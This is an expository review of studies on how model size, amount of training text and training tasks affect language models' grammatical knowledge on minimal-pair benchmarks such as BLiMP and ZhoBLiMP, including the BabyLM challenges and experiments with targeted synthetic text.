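In 2019, Marten van Schijndel, Aaron Mueller and Tal Linzen varied the size of their models and the amount of training text. They used recurrent networks, which transformers have since replaced. On minimal pairs, they found diminishing returns from more parameters and from more text.

Two years later, Yian Zhang, Alex Warstadt and colleagues studied how much text models need. Their models learned to fill in missing words using the words on both sides, rather than to write text from left to right. According to the summary in *Large GPT-like Models are Bad Babies* (Steuer, Mosbach and Klakow, 2023), these models did well on BLiMP after 10M to 100M tokens but needed far more text to do well on GLUE, which mostly tests sentence understanding.

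Several studies have since put the amount of text needed for English grammar at about 100M tokens. *ZhoBLiMP* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) points out that these studies often trained their models on the same 100M tokens more than once. The figure therefore counts distinct tokens, and the models may have processed several times as many. It also cites a 2024 study by Ethan Wilcox and colleagues, in which repeated passes over 100M tokens improved BLiMP scores, but the gains soon shrank.

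In *TinyStories* (2023), Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li trained models with fewer than 10M parameters on simple children's stories with a reduced vocabulary. The models learned to write similar stories in fluent English, which shows that a few million parameters are enough for a small part of the language. The result does not show how much English grammar the models know, because free writing is a poor test of grammar and the models did not have to learn how thousands of less common words behave.

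### Five sizes and four corpora in Chinese

Liu and colleagues varied both model size and training text, working in Chinese to see whether conclusions about English hold elsewhere. They first built ZhoBLiMP, a Chinese counterpart to BLiMP. Eight linguists collected contrasts from a Chinese syntax textbook, journal articles and BLiMP, and wrote templates for them, as was done for BLiMP. ZhoBLiMP has 118 test types in 15 groups, with 300 minimal pairs per type. The sentence with the higher average log-probability per token counts as the model's choice. Fifty native speakers judged a sample of the pairs and chose the intended sentence 94.6 percent of the time.

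The researchers then trained models of five sizes: 14M, 70M, 160M, 410M and 1.4B parameters. They named the models Zh-Pythia because they copied the designs of Pythia, a family of English models from the research group EleutherAI. The training text was 3 billion tokens from more than 7,000 Chinese books, including fiction, history and popular science. The researchers drew corpora of 10M, 100M, 1B and 3B tokens from this text. They trained each size on each corpus for one pass, which gave 20 combinations, and repeated the training with three random seeds.

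Adding parameters improved accuracy at first and then hardly at all. Accuracy was 69.9 percent at 14M parameters, about 75 at 70M, 80.3 at 160M and 83.0 at 1.4B, with less than a point between the 410M and 1.4B models. It rose by 9.8 points per tenfold increase in size from 14M to 160M, but by only 2.9 from 160M to 1.4B. The curve therefore flattens even on a logarithmic axis, unlike the straight line that Collado-Montañez and colleagues fitted to the overall scores of released models.

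Increasing the training text from 10M to 100M tokens raised accuracy by 14 points on average across the five model sizes, more than any tenfold increase in parameters did. Going beyond 100M tokens added over 5 points more. Liu and colleagues concluded that a model with about 500M parameters can learn most of Chinese grammar from one pass over 1B tokens. The 1B-token figure is ten times the usual estimate for English, but the English models often made several passes over their text, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The 500M figure is also somewhat arbitrary, since the 160M model had already passed 80 percent on the largest corpus.

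The best Zh-Pythia model matched the 82.9 percent score of Qwen2.5-32B, which has about 23 times as many parameters and was trained on far more text. Scores for Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi-1.5 also plateaued, changing little above 1.5B parameters, and the largest Gemma and Yi models did worse than smaller ones. Of the four released families, only InternLM2.5 improved steadily, by about two points from 1.8B to 7B and two more from 7B to 20B.

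The best models still scored more than 11 points below the native speakers, so this plateau is not a ceiling effect. Models with equal averages can still differ in what they know, as the scores for some of the groups show.

| Group (percent correct) | Zh-Pythia 14M | Zh-Pythia 160M | Zh-Pythia 1.4B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-32B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb phrases | 89.8 | 94.7 | 94.0 | 92.1 | 90.6 | 93.9 |
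| Questions | 77.0 | 92.1 | 92.0 | 88.3 | 86.8 | 97.5 |
| Passives | 67.9 | 80.5 | 80.6 | 86.4 | 88.1 | 95.0 |
| Words that need a negative context | 53.4 | 72.0 | 81.8 | 68.0 | 73.7 | 93.3 |
| Classifiers | 48.6 | 71.4 | 79.3 | 67.1 | 72.7 | 94.0 |
| Anaphora | 43.6 | 39.9 | 56.4 | 55.2 | 63.4 | 85.6 |
| Ellipsis | 34.9 | 46.5 | 50.9 | 51.1 | 54.1 | 92.1 |
| Quantifiers | 51.4 | 50.9 | 49.9 | 31.5 | 71.2 | 96.4 |
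| All 118 test types | 69.9 | 80.3 | 83.0 | 80.0 | 82.9 | 94.6 |

Qwen2.5-32B does better than the largest Zh-Pythia model on passives and quantifiers. Zh-Pythia does better on questions, words that need a negative context, and classifiers, which are the words that Chinese puts between a number and a noun. For example, "eight dancers" needs the classifier *wèi*, which is for people, rather than *tiáo*, which is for long, thin things. Speakers have to learn which classifier goes with each noun, so training entirely on Chinese books may help Zh-Pythia here, but Liu and colleagues did not test that explanation.

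Between 160M and 1.4B parameters, more than half of the total improvement came from just 15 of the 118 test types, those covering anaphora and words that need a negative context. The other 103 types gained less than 1.5 points on average.

#### Anaphora, ellipsis and quantifiers

On these three groups, every model Liu and colleagues tested was more than 20 points below the native speakers. The anaphora pairs include sentences like "Her little brother hates himself" and the unacceptable "Her little brother hates herself". Chinese writes "he" and "she" with different characters, so the wrong pronoun in this pair repeats a character from the start of the sentence. A model that favours recently used characters would choose the wrong sentence, which might explain why the 14M and 160M models scored below 50 percent. The rise from 39.9 to 56.4 percent would then mean that the largest model had mostly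 lost this bias but had not yet learned the rule.

The ellipsis scores may partly reflect a flaw in the test. One sample pair contrasts "You played the violin, we played too" with a sentence that means roughly "You laughed all day, we laughed too". The second sentence is unacceptable in Chinese because its second half cannot leave out "all day". But the two sentences describe different events, and Hu and colleagues' theory requires both to express the same message. If many ellipsis pairs have this problem, a low score is weaker evidence of poor grammatical knowledge than it seems.

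The Zh-Pythia models show a floor effect on quantifiers, where a typical test pair contrasts "No one ate more than nine candies" with "No one ate at least nine candies". Their scores stayed at chance through a hundredfold increase in size. Size does seem to help some models trained on much more text. Qwen2.5 rose from 31.5 percent at 0.5B to 71.2 percent at 32B, and InternLM2.5 rose from 43.5 percent at 1.8B to 69.0 percent at 20B, but Gemma 2 stayed just below 48 percent at both 2B and 9B. There are only two types of quantifier test, so these scores depend heavily on how each one works.

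The three groups contain 11 of the 118 test types. Even if the 1.4B model reached human accuracy on all of them, its overall score would rise only from 83.0 to about 86.3. Most of the gap between the model and human speakers is therefore spread across constructions that the models get right only some of the time.

### Did the largest models have enough text?

The Chinese curve might flatten because the larger models had too little training text. On the full corpus, the 14M model had about 214 tokens per parameter, but the 1.4B model had only about two. A common rule of thumb from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla experiments is that about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a given amount of computing. By that standard, the 1.4B model, the largest Zh-Pythia model, had about a tenth of the recommended text. With more text, it might have outperformed the 410M model by a wider margin.

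Liu and colleagues also tested the original English Pythia models on BLiMP. EleutherAI trained every size on the same text, making one and a half passes over about 200 billion tokens. The 1.4B model therefore processed over 200 tokens per parameter, about as many as the smallest Chinese model. The scores still levelled off between 410M and 1B parameters. This is better evidence for a plateau than the flat BLiMP scores from other released families, because differences in training text cannot explain it. A shortage of text may still have lowered the top of the Chinese curve, but it can't fully explain why that curve flattens.

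*A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal in Reading* (2026) describes newer Chinese models of the same five sizes, each trained with one pass over 30 billion tokens of news, social media and blogs. The 1.4B model therefore gets about 21 tokens per parameter. The researchers built the models to study reading times, and they analyse 40 saved versions of each size from different points in training. Running ZhoBLiMP on those versions would show whether the largest Chinese model outperforms the smaller ones when trained on more text.

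### Many sizes on 100 million words

Steuer and colleagues trained 24 much smaller models on a single English corpus of 100M words, roughly the amount of language a 13-year-old has encountered. They trained each model for five passes over the corpus and averaged the results over three random seeds. The models had between 1 and 24 processing layers (depth) and represented each token as a list of between 192 and 1,536 numbers (width).

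The reported model sizes range from 0.74M to 682M parameters. These counts exclude the embedding table, which turns tokens into vectors and adds 38.6M parameters to every model. The smallest model therefore has about 39M parameters in total, so it isn't comparable to a 1M model in a study that counts all parameters.

BLiMP scores levelled off at around 50M parameters. The average covers the twelve BLiMP groups and five extra tests.

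| Test group (percent correct) | 0.74M | 43M | 682M |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Himself", "herself" and similar words | 95 | 97 | 98 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 62 | 87 | 88 |
| Ellipsis | 57 | 81 | 82 |
| Words such as "ever" | 53 | 75 | 70 |
| Islands | 54 | 65 | 70 |
| General terms such as "animal" for "dog" | 51 | 48 | 46 |
| Average of all 17 groups | 65 | 76 | 77 |

The first 58-fold increase in size added 11 points to the average score, and the next 16-fold increase added one. Scores on words like "himself" and "herself" were already near the maximum in the smallest model. Scores on subject-verb agreement rose steeply and then leveled off, while scores on islands were still improving at the largest size. Scores on the test of general terms stayed near chance at every size. All three kinds of plateau therefore appear in the same set of models.

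The shape of a model also mattered. Steuer and colleagues call the effect of depth and width minor compared with that of size, but their BLiMP scores suggest otherwise. Among models with about 30M parameters, one with a single very wide layer scored 68 percent, one with four layers scored 74, and a narrow one with sixteen layers scored 75. That seven-point spread is more than half the difference between the smallest and largest models in the study. A 24-layer model with only 11M parameters scored 73, well above the single-layer model with nearly three times as many. Comparing models that differ in both depth and size therefore partly measures the effect of depth.

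#### Better grammar, worse predictions of reading

The same models were also used to predict how long people take to read each word of a story. People tend to slow down at words they don't expect. A word's surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave it, measures how unexpected the word is to that model. Steuer and colleagues started with a statistical model that predicted reading times from a word's length, frequency and position, then measured how much adding surprisal improved the prediction.

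The second-smallest model, with two layers and 1.2M parameters outside the token table, improved the prediction most. In a follow-up with 18 of the models, the rank correlation between size and improvement was −0.61, where −1 would mean that every larger model improved the prediction less. The correlation was −0.75 when the researchers trained the models on Wikipedia articles instead, so the unusual mix of speech and children's books in the first corpus does not explain the result.

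A model can become better at distinguishing acceptable from unacceptable sentences while matching human readers less closely, so this result doesn't mean that larger models know less about language. Earlier researchers had suggested that large models predict words too well, because they can draw on a long context and far more text than a person has read. A word that makes a reader pause may therefore be easy for a large model to predict.

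### The BabyLM challenges

Steuer and colleagues did this work for the first BabyLM challenge, an annual contest to train the best model on about as much language as a child encounters. One track allows 100M words and another 10M. The organisers supply a corpus that includes speech to children, film subtitles, children's stories and Wikipedia articles in simple English, but entrants may assemble their own. The contest limits the amount of distinct text but not model size, so its results show how much skill people can get out of a small corpus but don't isolate the effect of model size.

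*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), the organisers' account of the 2023 round, reports that the winning entries scored higher on the organisers' evaluation than Llama 2, a much larger model that Meta had trained on far more text. The strongest entry the following year was GPT-BERT, which learns both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports a strong correlation between the computing used for training and the final score. Because the amount of distinct text is fixed, extra computing has to come from a larger model, more passes over the text or a method that needs more computing. The organisers noticed that more passes raised scores, which favoured teams with more hardware.

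They therefore limited repetition in 2025 (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*). Models in the 10M-word track could process at most 100M words in total, and models in the other tracks at most 1 billion. Both limits allow about ten passes over a full-sized corpus. With these limits, they found no strong relationship between the amount of computation and scores in the text-only tracks. This is consistent with repetition having caused much of the earlier correlation, but the two rounds also had different tests and entrants, which may explain some of the change.

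Some of the 2025 models trained on 100M words came close to a 70B Llama model on BLiMP. This is less remarkable than it sounds, because the BLiMP curve for released models is so flat that any model that reaches the plateau will score close to a much larger one. On GLUE, every entry scored well below both Llama and people.

The organisers' reference models allow a more informative comparison. The organisers trained GPT-BERT and the smallest GPT-2 design, which has about 124M parameters, on the same text for ten passes each. The scores below are averages over language tests including BLiMP and GLUE, and the GPT-BERT scores are for its best version.

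| Training text | GPT-BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10M words | 57.3 (31M parameters) | 49.1 (124M parameters) |
| 100M words | 63.0 (120M parameters) | 55.4 (124M parameters) |

When trained on 10M words, GPT-BERT outscored a GPT-2 model four times its size by about eight points. It also scored slightly higher than the GPT-2 model trained on ten times as much text. The advantage may not come entirely from GPT-BERT's design, because the organisers also used different training settings and describe their GPT-2 as a naive baseline. Even so, the gap is a reason not to infer how many parameters a score requires from any single curve, since a better method can reach the same score with a fraction of the parameters or the text.

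Charpentier and colleagues also tracked the models during training. BLiMP scores rose with the number of words processed in every model. The models made no progress at forming the past tense of invented verbs, such as "veed", for the first 10M to 50M words, then began to improve. The researchers wanted to test sentence understanding by asking the models questions, but models trained on so little text could not answer reliably. Their explanation is that the ability to learn from the prompt appears only after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. For models this small, direct scoring can detect grammatical knowledge that asking questions would not.

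*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track covering English, Dutch and Chinese for the fourth round of BabyLM, held at the language-processing conference EMNLP in 2026. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) reports another comparison at a fixed size, from a separate contest for Chinese. The organisers trained four models with about 14M parameters each on the same corpus. Their designs followed BERT, which fills in missing words; Pythia; T5, which has separate parts for reading and writing; and Mamba, which processes text through a running summary. The best design at this size depended on the ability tested. BERT did best on language understanding and on a set of tests that compare models with people, while Mamba did best on Chinese characters.

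### Changing the training task

Nearly all of these models learned by predicting words. In *Enhancing Linguistic Competence of Language Models through Pre-training with Language Learning Tasks*, Yamaguchi, Mi and Aletras (2026) asked whether other exercises would teach grammar better. They wrote a program that turns ordinary text into 14 kinds of exercise, such as correcting typing errors, restoring missing spaces, putting shuffled sentences back in order and filling in the middle of a passage. The original text supplies the answers, so no one has to write or label anything.

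The researchers trained models with 500M and 1B parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, counting repeats. They trained some models only on ordinary text and others on a mixture of text and exercises. They also varied the supply of source text, so that the models trained only on ordinary text made either one pass over 100B distinct tokens or about 2.4 passes over 42B. This design comes close to varying model size, the amount of distinct text and the training task separately.

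| Training (BLiMP, percent correct) | 500M | 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text, 100B distinct tokens | 78.6 | 79.0 |
| Ordinary text, 42B distinct tokens, repeated | 78.1 | 78.9 |
| Text and exercises, plentiful source text | 80.2 | 80.8 |
| Text and exercises, 42B source tokens | 80.9 | 81.2 |

Doubling the number of parameters added between 0.3 and 0.8 points. Replacing the repeated text with new text added between 0.1 and 0.5. The exercises added between 1.6 and 2.8, enough for the 500M models trained with them to beat the 1B models trained without them. Yamaguchi and colleagues trained only one model per setting, so the smallest of these differences may be due to chance. The benefit of the exercises is more convincing because it appeared at both sizes and with both repeated and new text.

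Both 1B models trained on ordinary text had far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Their tiny lead over the 500M models therefore supports the finding of a plateau in the English Pythia models, which also had plenty of text.

The largest gains came on islands (limits on moving question words). In the plentiful setting, the exercises raised the 1B model's score from 60.2 to 71.5 percent. Without them, doubling the model's size to 1B had lowered the score from 63.0 to 60.2 percent. Adding examples of rare constructions to the training text is another way to improve it. Agreement between nouns and words like "this" and "these" did not improve, probably because the ordinary models already scored above 93 percent.

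Part of the gain may come from the exercises' resemblance to BLiMP, since repairing a scrambled sentence takes some sense of what is wrong with it. But nine of the 14 exercises also beat ordinary text when the researchers used each one alone for 25B tokens, and one of the nine was counting characters, which looks nothing like judging a minimal pair.

When the source text was limited, the exercises lowered the larger model's scores on tests of reading, common sense and general language modelling. The 1B model that did the exercises scored 1.4 points lower on average than the one that reread the text, with one of the largest losses on science questions. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that rereading helps a model retain facts, so replacing some of it with exercises improved the model's grammar but reduced its knowledge.

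## Which constructions do larger models still get wrong, and is size the remedy?

Each BLiMP average covers 67 test types, and on some of them even a model with 70 billion parameters scores little better than chance. Renduchintala and Bhatia singled out four of these types. The example pairs below follow the test's templates.

- "Only" with "ever": "Only the guests who Anna invited will ever return" is acceptable, but "The guests who only Anna invited will ever return" is not. "Only" must apply to the whole sentence to make "ever" possible, and in the bad sentence it applies just to who did the inviting.
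- Reflexive reconstruction: "It's herself who Maria blamed" is acceptable, but "It's herself who blamed Maria" is not. English speakers interpret "herself" as if it followed the verb, as in "Maria blamed herself".
- "There" with "each": "Each guest was there annoying Paul" is acceptable, but "There was each guest annoying Paul" is not. English allows "there was a guest" but not "there was each guest".
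- Subject islands: "Who did Anna's criticising Paul upset?" is acceptable, but "Who did Anna's criticising upset Paul?" is not. In the bad sentence, "who" is the person Anna criticised, and English does not let a question word leave a phrase that serves as the subject.

| Model (percent correct) | All of BLiMP | "Only" with "ever" | Reflexive reconstruction | "There" with "each" | Subject islands |
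|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 124M, 100M tokens | 74.8 | 20.9 | 37.2 | 23.4 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2 124M, 10B tokens | 80.1 | 57.8 | 36.2 | 23.2 | 44.5 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 80.0 | 44.0 | 33.7 | 33.5 | 45.4 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 81.5 | 63.2 | 53.6 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Llama-3 8B | 83.4 | 61.3 | 55.0 | 62.3 | 56.4 |
| Llama-3 70B | 84.2 | 63.8 | 49.6 | 57.6 | 49.9 |

Larger models do better on most of these four types, but no model reached 65 percent on any of them. Between 135M and 70B parameters, scores rose by 24 points on "there" with "each", 20 on "only" with "ever" and 16 on reflexive reconstruction, but by less than 5 on subject islands. From 8B to 70B, three of the four scores fell by about five to seven points while the BLiMP average rose by 0.8. The Llama-3 models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

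Training on more text did not reliably help either. When Renduchintala and Bhatia trained the same GPT-2 design on 100 times as much web text, its score on "only" with "ever" rose by 37 points, but its scores on reflexive reconstruction and "there" with "each" did not improve.

### Scores below chance

Guessing would give about 50 percent, so a model that scores 23 percent on a construction must be biased towards the wrong answer.

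Some BLiMP test types can reveal a general preference for one word over another, because they test the same choice in both directions. "Tom knows that the man who called wants tea" is acceptable, but not with "what" in place of "that". Without "tea", "Tom knows what the man who called wants" is acceptable, and the version with "that" is incomplete. The GPT-2 model trained on 100M tokens scored 97.5 percent when "that" was correct and 23.8 percent when "what" was correct. A model that always gave "that" the higher probability would score 100 percent in the first case and zero in the second. Most of the 97.5 percent probably comes from a general preference for "that", so it is weak evidence that the model has learned the rule.

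Warstadt and colleagues saw the same pattern in all the models they tested in 2019. They warned that conclusions about a construction should rest on several types of test, because the same habit can make a model pass one and fail another.

### Where the failures cluster

In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Nora Graichen, Iria de-Dios-Flores and Gemma Boleda reviewed 337 articles on what language models know about syntax. Eleven of them give BLiMP scores by type of construction, for a total of 368 scores. The median score was above 85 percent for every kind of agreement. It was below 75 percent for islands, quantifiers, words such as "ever", the phrases a verb can take, and binding (the rules on which noun a word like "herself" can refer to).

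The reviewers say that most of the weaker groups involve both grammar and meaning. Many theories hold that a misplaced "ever" is wrong because the sentence's meaning contains a contradiction or a failed assumption, and Warstadt and colleagues had suggested that a model may find this harder to learn from text than a plural ending. Ellipsis is an exception because several models match people on it even though it also depends on meaning, but BLiMP covers only a few special cases of it.

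Models look much better when their scores are averaged by group than they do in the table above. Only eight of the 368 group scores fall below 50 percent, and the best model matches or beats human accuracy in seven of the eleven groups that the reviewers compared. But these averages can hide low scores on individual types. Renduchintala and Bhatia's GPT-2 model averages about 74 percent on the seven binding types, but it scores 100 percent on one of them and 37 percent on reflexive reconstruction.

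The review is weaker evidence about size than it first appears. Its regression, which estimates the effect of each factor on scores, omits the number of parameters. It includes the amount of training text and whether a model uses the words on both sides of a gap, as BERT does, or only the preceding words. The reported advantage of larger models comes from a plot of scores against size, which cannot separate the effect of size from that of training text. Every model in the plot with more than one billion parameters uses only the preceding words, and such models scored about nine points lower than the others in the regression.

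The reviewers also analysed 1,557 accuracy scores from other tests, covering 113 languages. Agreement was again easier than average, while negation and the phrases that verbs take were harder. Scores were higher in languages with more digital resources. The reviewers leave open whether larger models do better because they generalise better or because they memorise more examples.

### How a model comes to favour the wrong sentence

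Models learn some constructions from much less text than others. In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020), nearly all the improvement on agreement came between 1M and 10M words of training text. Accuracy on questions and islands improved more slowly and kept improving up to 100M words. These are averages, though, and accuracy on particular sentences can fall during training.

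*Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (Michaelov and Arnett, 2025) shows how this happens. The researchers used Pythia models with 14M to 410M parameters, saved at many points in training. EleutherAI had trained ten copies of each size from different random starting points, so the researchers could check that a pattern held across runs. They compared the probabilities of two verb forms after beginnings such as "The athlete near the bikes", where "is" is correct but the nearest noun is plural.

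At first, the models gave "is" a higher probability than "are" almost everywhere, because "is" is more common, so they were right about nearly all singular subjects and wrong about nearly all plural ones. Next, they began to match the verb to the noun just before it. Accuracy rose for plural subjects like "The athletes" but fell sharply for "The athlete near the bikes", where the nearest noun is plural. Later, accuracy improved on all kinds of sentence, so accuracy on "The athlete near the bikes" followed a U-shaped curve. Most other verbs showed the reverse pattern, because plural forms like "know" are more common than singular forms like "knows".

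The average over all the sentences showed none of this, only a flat period and then a rise. The rise was faster and more complete in the larger models and began later in the 14M models. Michaelov and Arnett suggest that models first learn the frequencies of single words, then of word pairs, then of longer sequences. They call the study exploratory, and it covers only agreement in English sentences where a phrase like "near the bikes" separates the subject from the verb.

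Other constructions show similar drops. In 2024, Bastian Bunzeck and Sina Zarrieß tracked the BLiMP scores of ten models during training. According to the summary in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (Manna, Snyder and Tabor, 2026), some curves rose steadily, others were S-shaped or U-shaped, and some followed no clear pattern. Liu and colleagues also found U-shaped curves for many Chinese constructions. In Renduchintala and Bhatia's GPT-2 model, accuracy on reflexive reconstruction rose early, then gradually fell as training continued up to 10 billion tokens.

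BLiMP's design may make such swings look larger because the thousand pairs in each test type share a template. If two competing patterns are almost equally strong in a model, a small shift between them can reverse its choice on hundreds of pairs at once. A single score from the end of training may therefore depend partly on when training stopped.

#### Misleading word pairs

Manna and colleagues asked why some of these wrong preferences last. They trained a model of Meta's OPT design on the 100M-word BabyLM corpus and, at many points in training, compared how predictable the good and bad sentences were. In 24 of the 67 test types, the bad sentences were on average more predictable both early in training and at the end.

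They propose that frequent word pairs mislead the model at the stage when it relies mostly on the previous word. For example, "Patrick is irritating to talk to" is acceptable, but "Patrick is about to talk to" is not. The error appears only at the end, where the bad sentence is missing a person to talk to. But the sentences first differ much earlier, and there "is about" is 649 times as common as "is irritating" in a large corpus of American English. A model that uses only neighbouring words will therefore favour the bad sentence, and by the time it can connect the beginning with the end, that preference may be hard to undo.

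Manna and colleagues set aside ten of the 24 types because the difference was slight or the sentences were badly matched. They judged that word pairs pointed the wrong way in 12 of the remaining 14. Among the types that the model got right from the start, they considered 30 suitable and judged that word pairs pointed the right way in all of them.

These numbers fit the idea well, but the researchers made the judgements by hand and already knew which types the model had got wrong. They planned to test the idea with an actual word-pair model. Their OPT model also scored below even the five-word model from the original BLiMP paper, so some of its lasting errors may reflect too little training. Renduchintala and Bhatia's GPT-2 model, trained on a similar amount of different text, scored above 90 percent on four of the 24 types. The results still overlap on many of the hard cases, since eight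 of the nine types on which the GPT-2 model scored below chance are among the 24.

### Adding the missing sentences

If frequent patterns lead models astray, more examples of the right pattern might correct them. Renduchintala and Bhatia tested this on the nine types where GPT-2 scored below 50 percent. They include the four above and the type in which "what" is correct. These are the other four:

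- "Ever" in questions: "Will Anna ever sing?" against "Anna will ever sing."
- Echo questions: "Anna will buy which car?" against "Which will Anna buy car?"
- Joined questions: "Which books will Anna read and Paul sell?" against "Which will Anna read books and Paul sell?"
- Reflexive after a nearer noun: "The women who helped Alice blamed themselves" against "The women who helped Alice blamed herself".

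They trained GPT-2 small, which has 124M parameters, for 20 passes over 100M tokens of web text. For each of the nine types, they then replaced 1 percent of the web text with synthetic text and trained a new model from scratch. A larger language model, GPT-OSS 120B, wrote the synthetic text in many genres, from news to poetry. The instructions for each document included the template of the target construction and a few common words chosen at random. For each type, the million synthetic tokens contained about 3,000 sentences of that type. They also trained a control model whose synthetic text did not target any construction.

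They repeated the experiment with a tenth and a hundredth as much targeted text. The number of target sentences in each column is approximate.

| Test type (percent correct) | Web text only | Untargeted synthetic text | 30 target sentences | 300 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Only" with "ever" | 20.9 | 17.0 | 41.9 | 31.0 | 69.4 |
| "There" with "each" | 23.4 | 12.6 | 13.2 | 25.2 | 51.8 |
| "What" against "that" | 23.8 | 24.6 | 26.4 | 28.6 | 41.2 |
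| "Ever" in questions | 30.8 | 25.2 | 38.1 | 35.1 | 44.2 |
| Reflexive reconstruction | 37.2 | 44.7 | 72.3 | 71.3 | 78.9 |
| Subject islands | 40.4 | 31.3 | 40.5 | 43.9 | 52.2 |
| Echo questions | 45.3 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 52.5 | 63.2 |
| Joined questions | 46.5 | 40.7 | 52.7 | 59.3 | 62.4 |
| Reflexive after a nearer noun | 49.0 | 50.4 | 46.1 | 49.6 | 46.0 |

With about 3,000 target sentences, accuracy rose by 12 to 49 points on eight of the nine types. The control model did worse than the original on six types, so synthetic text alone does not explain the gains. About 30 sentences raised the score on reflexive reconstruction from 37.2 to 72.3 percent, although the model read each one 20 times. The far larger Llama-3 70B scored 49.6 percent on the same pairs.

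However much text they were trained on, models did not get better at matching a reflexive to the right noun when another noun was nearer. For example, "Alice" may come between "women" and "themselves". Renduchintala and Bhatia suggest that the distance and the misleading noun together make this construction hard, and that models might need many more examples to learn it.

The paper concludes that a shortage of examples is the main obstacle for the other eight types, and that a small model can learn them. The average BLiMP score generally stayed the same or rose slightly, so the added text did little harm overall.

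#### Is a shortage of examples the main obstacle?

The researchers trained only one model for each setting, and scores can vary a good deal between models. On "only" with "ever", the models whose synthetic text targeted other constructions scored from 26 to 45 percent, so some of the 48.5-point gain could be due to chance. But on eight of the nine types, the model trained on that type outscored all ten others, including the original and the control, and that is very unlikely to happen by chance.

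How much the models learned is less clear. Accuracy after training on 3,000 examples was still below chance on "what" against "that" and on "ever" in questions, and about at chance on subject islands and on "there" with "each". Only four of the nine types ended clearly above 50 percent. Renduchintala and Bhatia rightly reply that exposure helps, since even the types that stayed below chance improved substantially, but this does not show that more exposure would be enough.

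The gains may also be narrow, because the synthetic sentences follow the same templates as the test. The random words and varied genres make it unlikely that the model memorised the test sentences, but it could still have learned that a name often follows "It's herself who", which is enough to choose correctly without learning what "herself" refers to. If the model had learned something general about reflexives, it should also have improved on other test types that use them. After training on reflexive reconstruction, its score changed by 42 points on that type but by no more than about six on each of the other six binding types.

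Another of the models gave a similar result. Training on sentences like "Tom knows what the man who called wants" raised accuracy on that type by 17 points. Accuracy on a shorter version, like "Tom knows what the man wants", stayed at 52 percent. Accuracy fell by 5 points on the opposite type, where "that" is correct, so part of the gain was probably just a weaker preference for "that".

Renduchintala and Bhatia say that training on one type of construction often improved scores on related types. Several models improved greatly on a type that contrasts "Only Anna would ever complain" with "Even Anna would ever complain". The original model scored 55.1 percent on it, and the model trained on "only" with "ever" scored 98.4. But the model trained on echo questions scored 97.1, although those questions contain neither "only" nor "ever". The original model's low score may therefore have been partly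 bad luck. The researchers acknowledge that they do not know why training on one type can help or hurt others.

The shortage of examples may be relative rather than absolute. At 30 sentences per 100M tokens, Llama's 15 trillion tokens would contain about 4.5 million sentences like "It's herself who Maria blamed". Either such sentences are much rarer than that in ordinary text, or Llama's training data includes plenty of them and more common patterns outweigh them. Manna and colleagues point to one such pattern. In the bad sentence, a verb directly follows "who", as in "who blamed Maria", which is more frequent in English than "who Maria blamed". If that is the cause, adding more ordinary text would not help, because it would not change how common the construction is relative to its competitors. This would explain why 100 times as much web text did not help GPT-2 with reflexive reconstruction.

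Renduchintala and Bhatia note that they trained only one small model of one design, covered nine of the 67 types and never used more than 1 percent synthetic text, and they do not claim to have settled what larger models need. Still, their experiment shows that a 124M model has the capacity to learn some constructions that it fails to learn from web text. Its low scores on those constructions are therefore poor evidence that it has too few parameters.

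### Learning a construction without examples

A construction can be rare and still be easy to learn. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) trained models on a modest amount of text from which they had removed every phrase like "a beautiful five days". The models still learned this unusual construction to some extent, through related constructions that remained in the text, such as "a few days".

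Together with the previous experiments, this suggests that how well a model handles a rare construction depends heavily on related, more common ones. Phrases like "a few days" can help a model handle "a beautiful five days" without any direct examples. For reflexive reconstruction, the more common patterns seem to lead models to the wrong answer. No one has tested this comparison directly, but it would explain why rarity alone is a poor predictor of what models get wrong.

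The reviewers left open whether models generalise or memorise. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) looked for both in models with 35M, 60M and 130M parameters. For each BLiMP pair, the researchers found the shortest phrase that contains the contrast and the words needed to judge it, then searched the training text for that exact phrase. On five test types, the models generally reached 80 percent accuracy on pairs whose phrase had appeared in the text before they did so on the other pairs.

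The models thus did well on familiar phrases first and then on new ones, all within about 200M tokens. The delay may not come entirely from memorising phrases, because phrases that appear in the text also tend to contain more common words, and the comparison with random groups of pairs did not control for that. The five types were also selected partly for showing a delay. Muckatira and colleagues considered only types that the models learned neither too early nor too late, which left six, and then dropped one that showed no delay. Still, the models' eventual success on unseen phrases is hard to explain by memorisation of exact wording, and it fits the small effect of rare vocabulary in *FreqBLiMP*.

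### Faulty test items

Some failures come from the test. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) re-examines the 348 BLiMP pairs that had each been judged by about 20 people. In 19 pairs (5.5 percent), no more than half of the judges chose the sentence that BLiMP counts as correct. For example, BLiMP counts "James is pleasant to flee from" as correct and "James is apt to flee from" as incorrect, but the judges were evenly split.

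If this sample is typical, faulty items lower the highest achievable score by about 5 points, which explains at most about a third of the 16-point gap between Llama-3 70B and a perfect score.

The effect on a single test type could be much larger. Warstadt and colleagues accepted a type if most judges agreed with the intended answer on at least four of five sample pairs. If people rejected the intended answer in 20 percent of a type's pairs, a model that matched human judgments exactly would score only 80 percent. Five pairs are also a small sample of a thousand, so a type with faulty answers in 40 percent of its pairs would still pass about one time in three.

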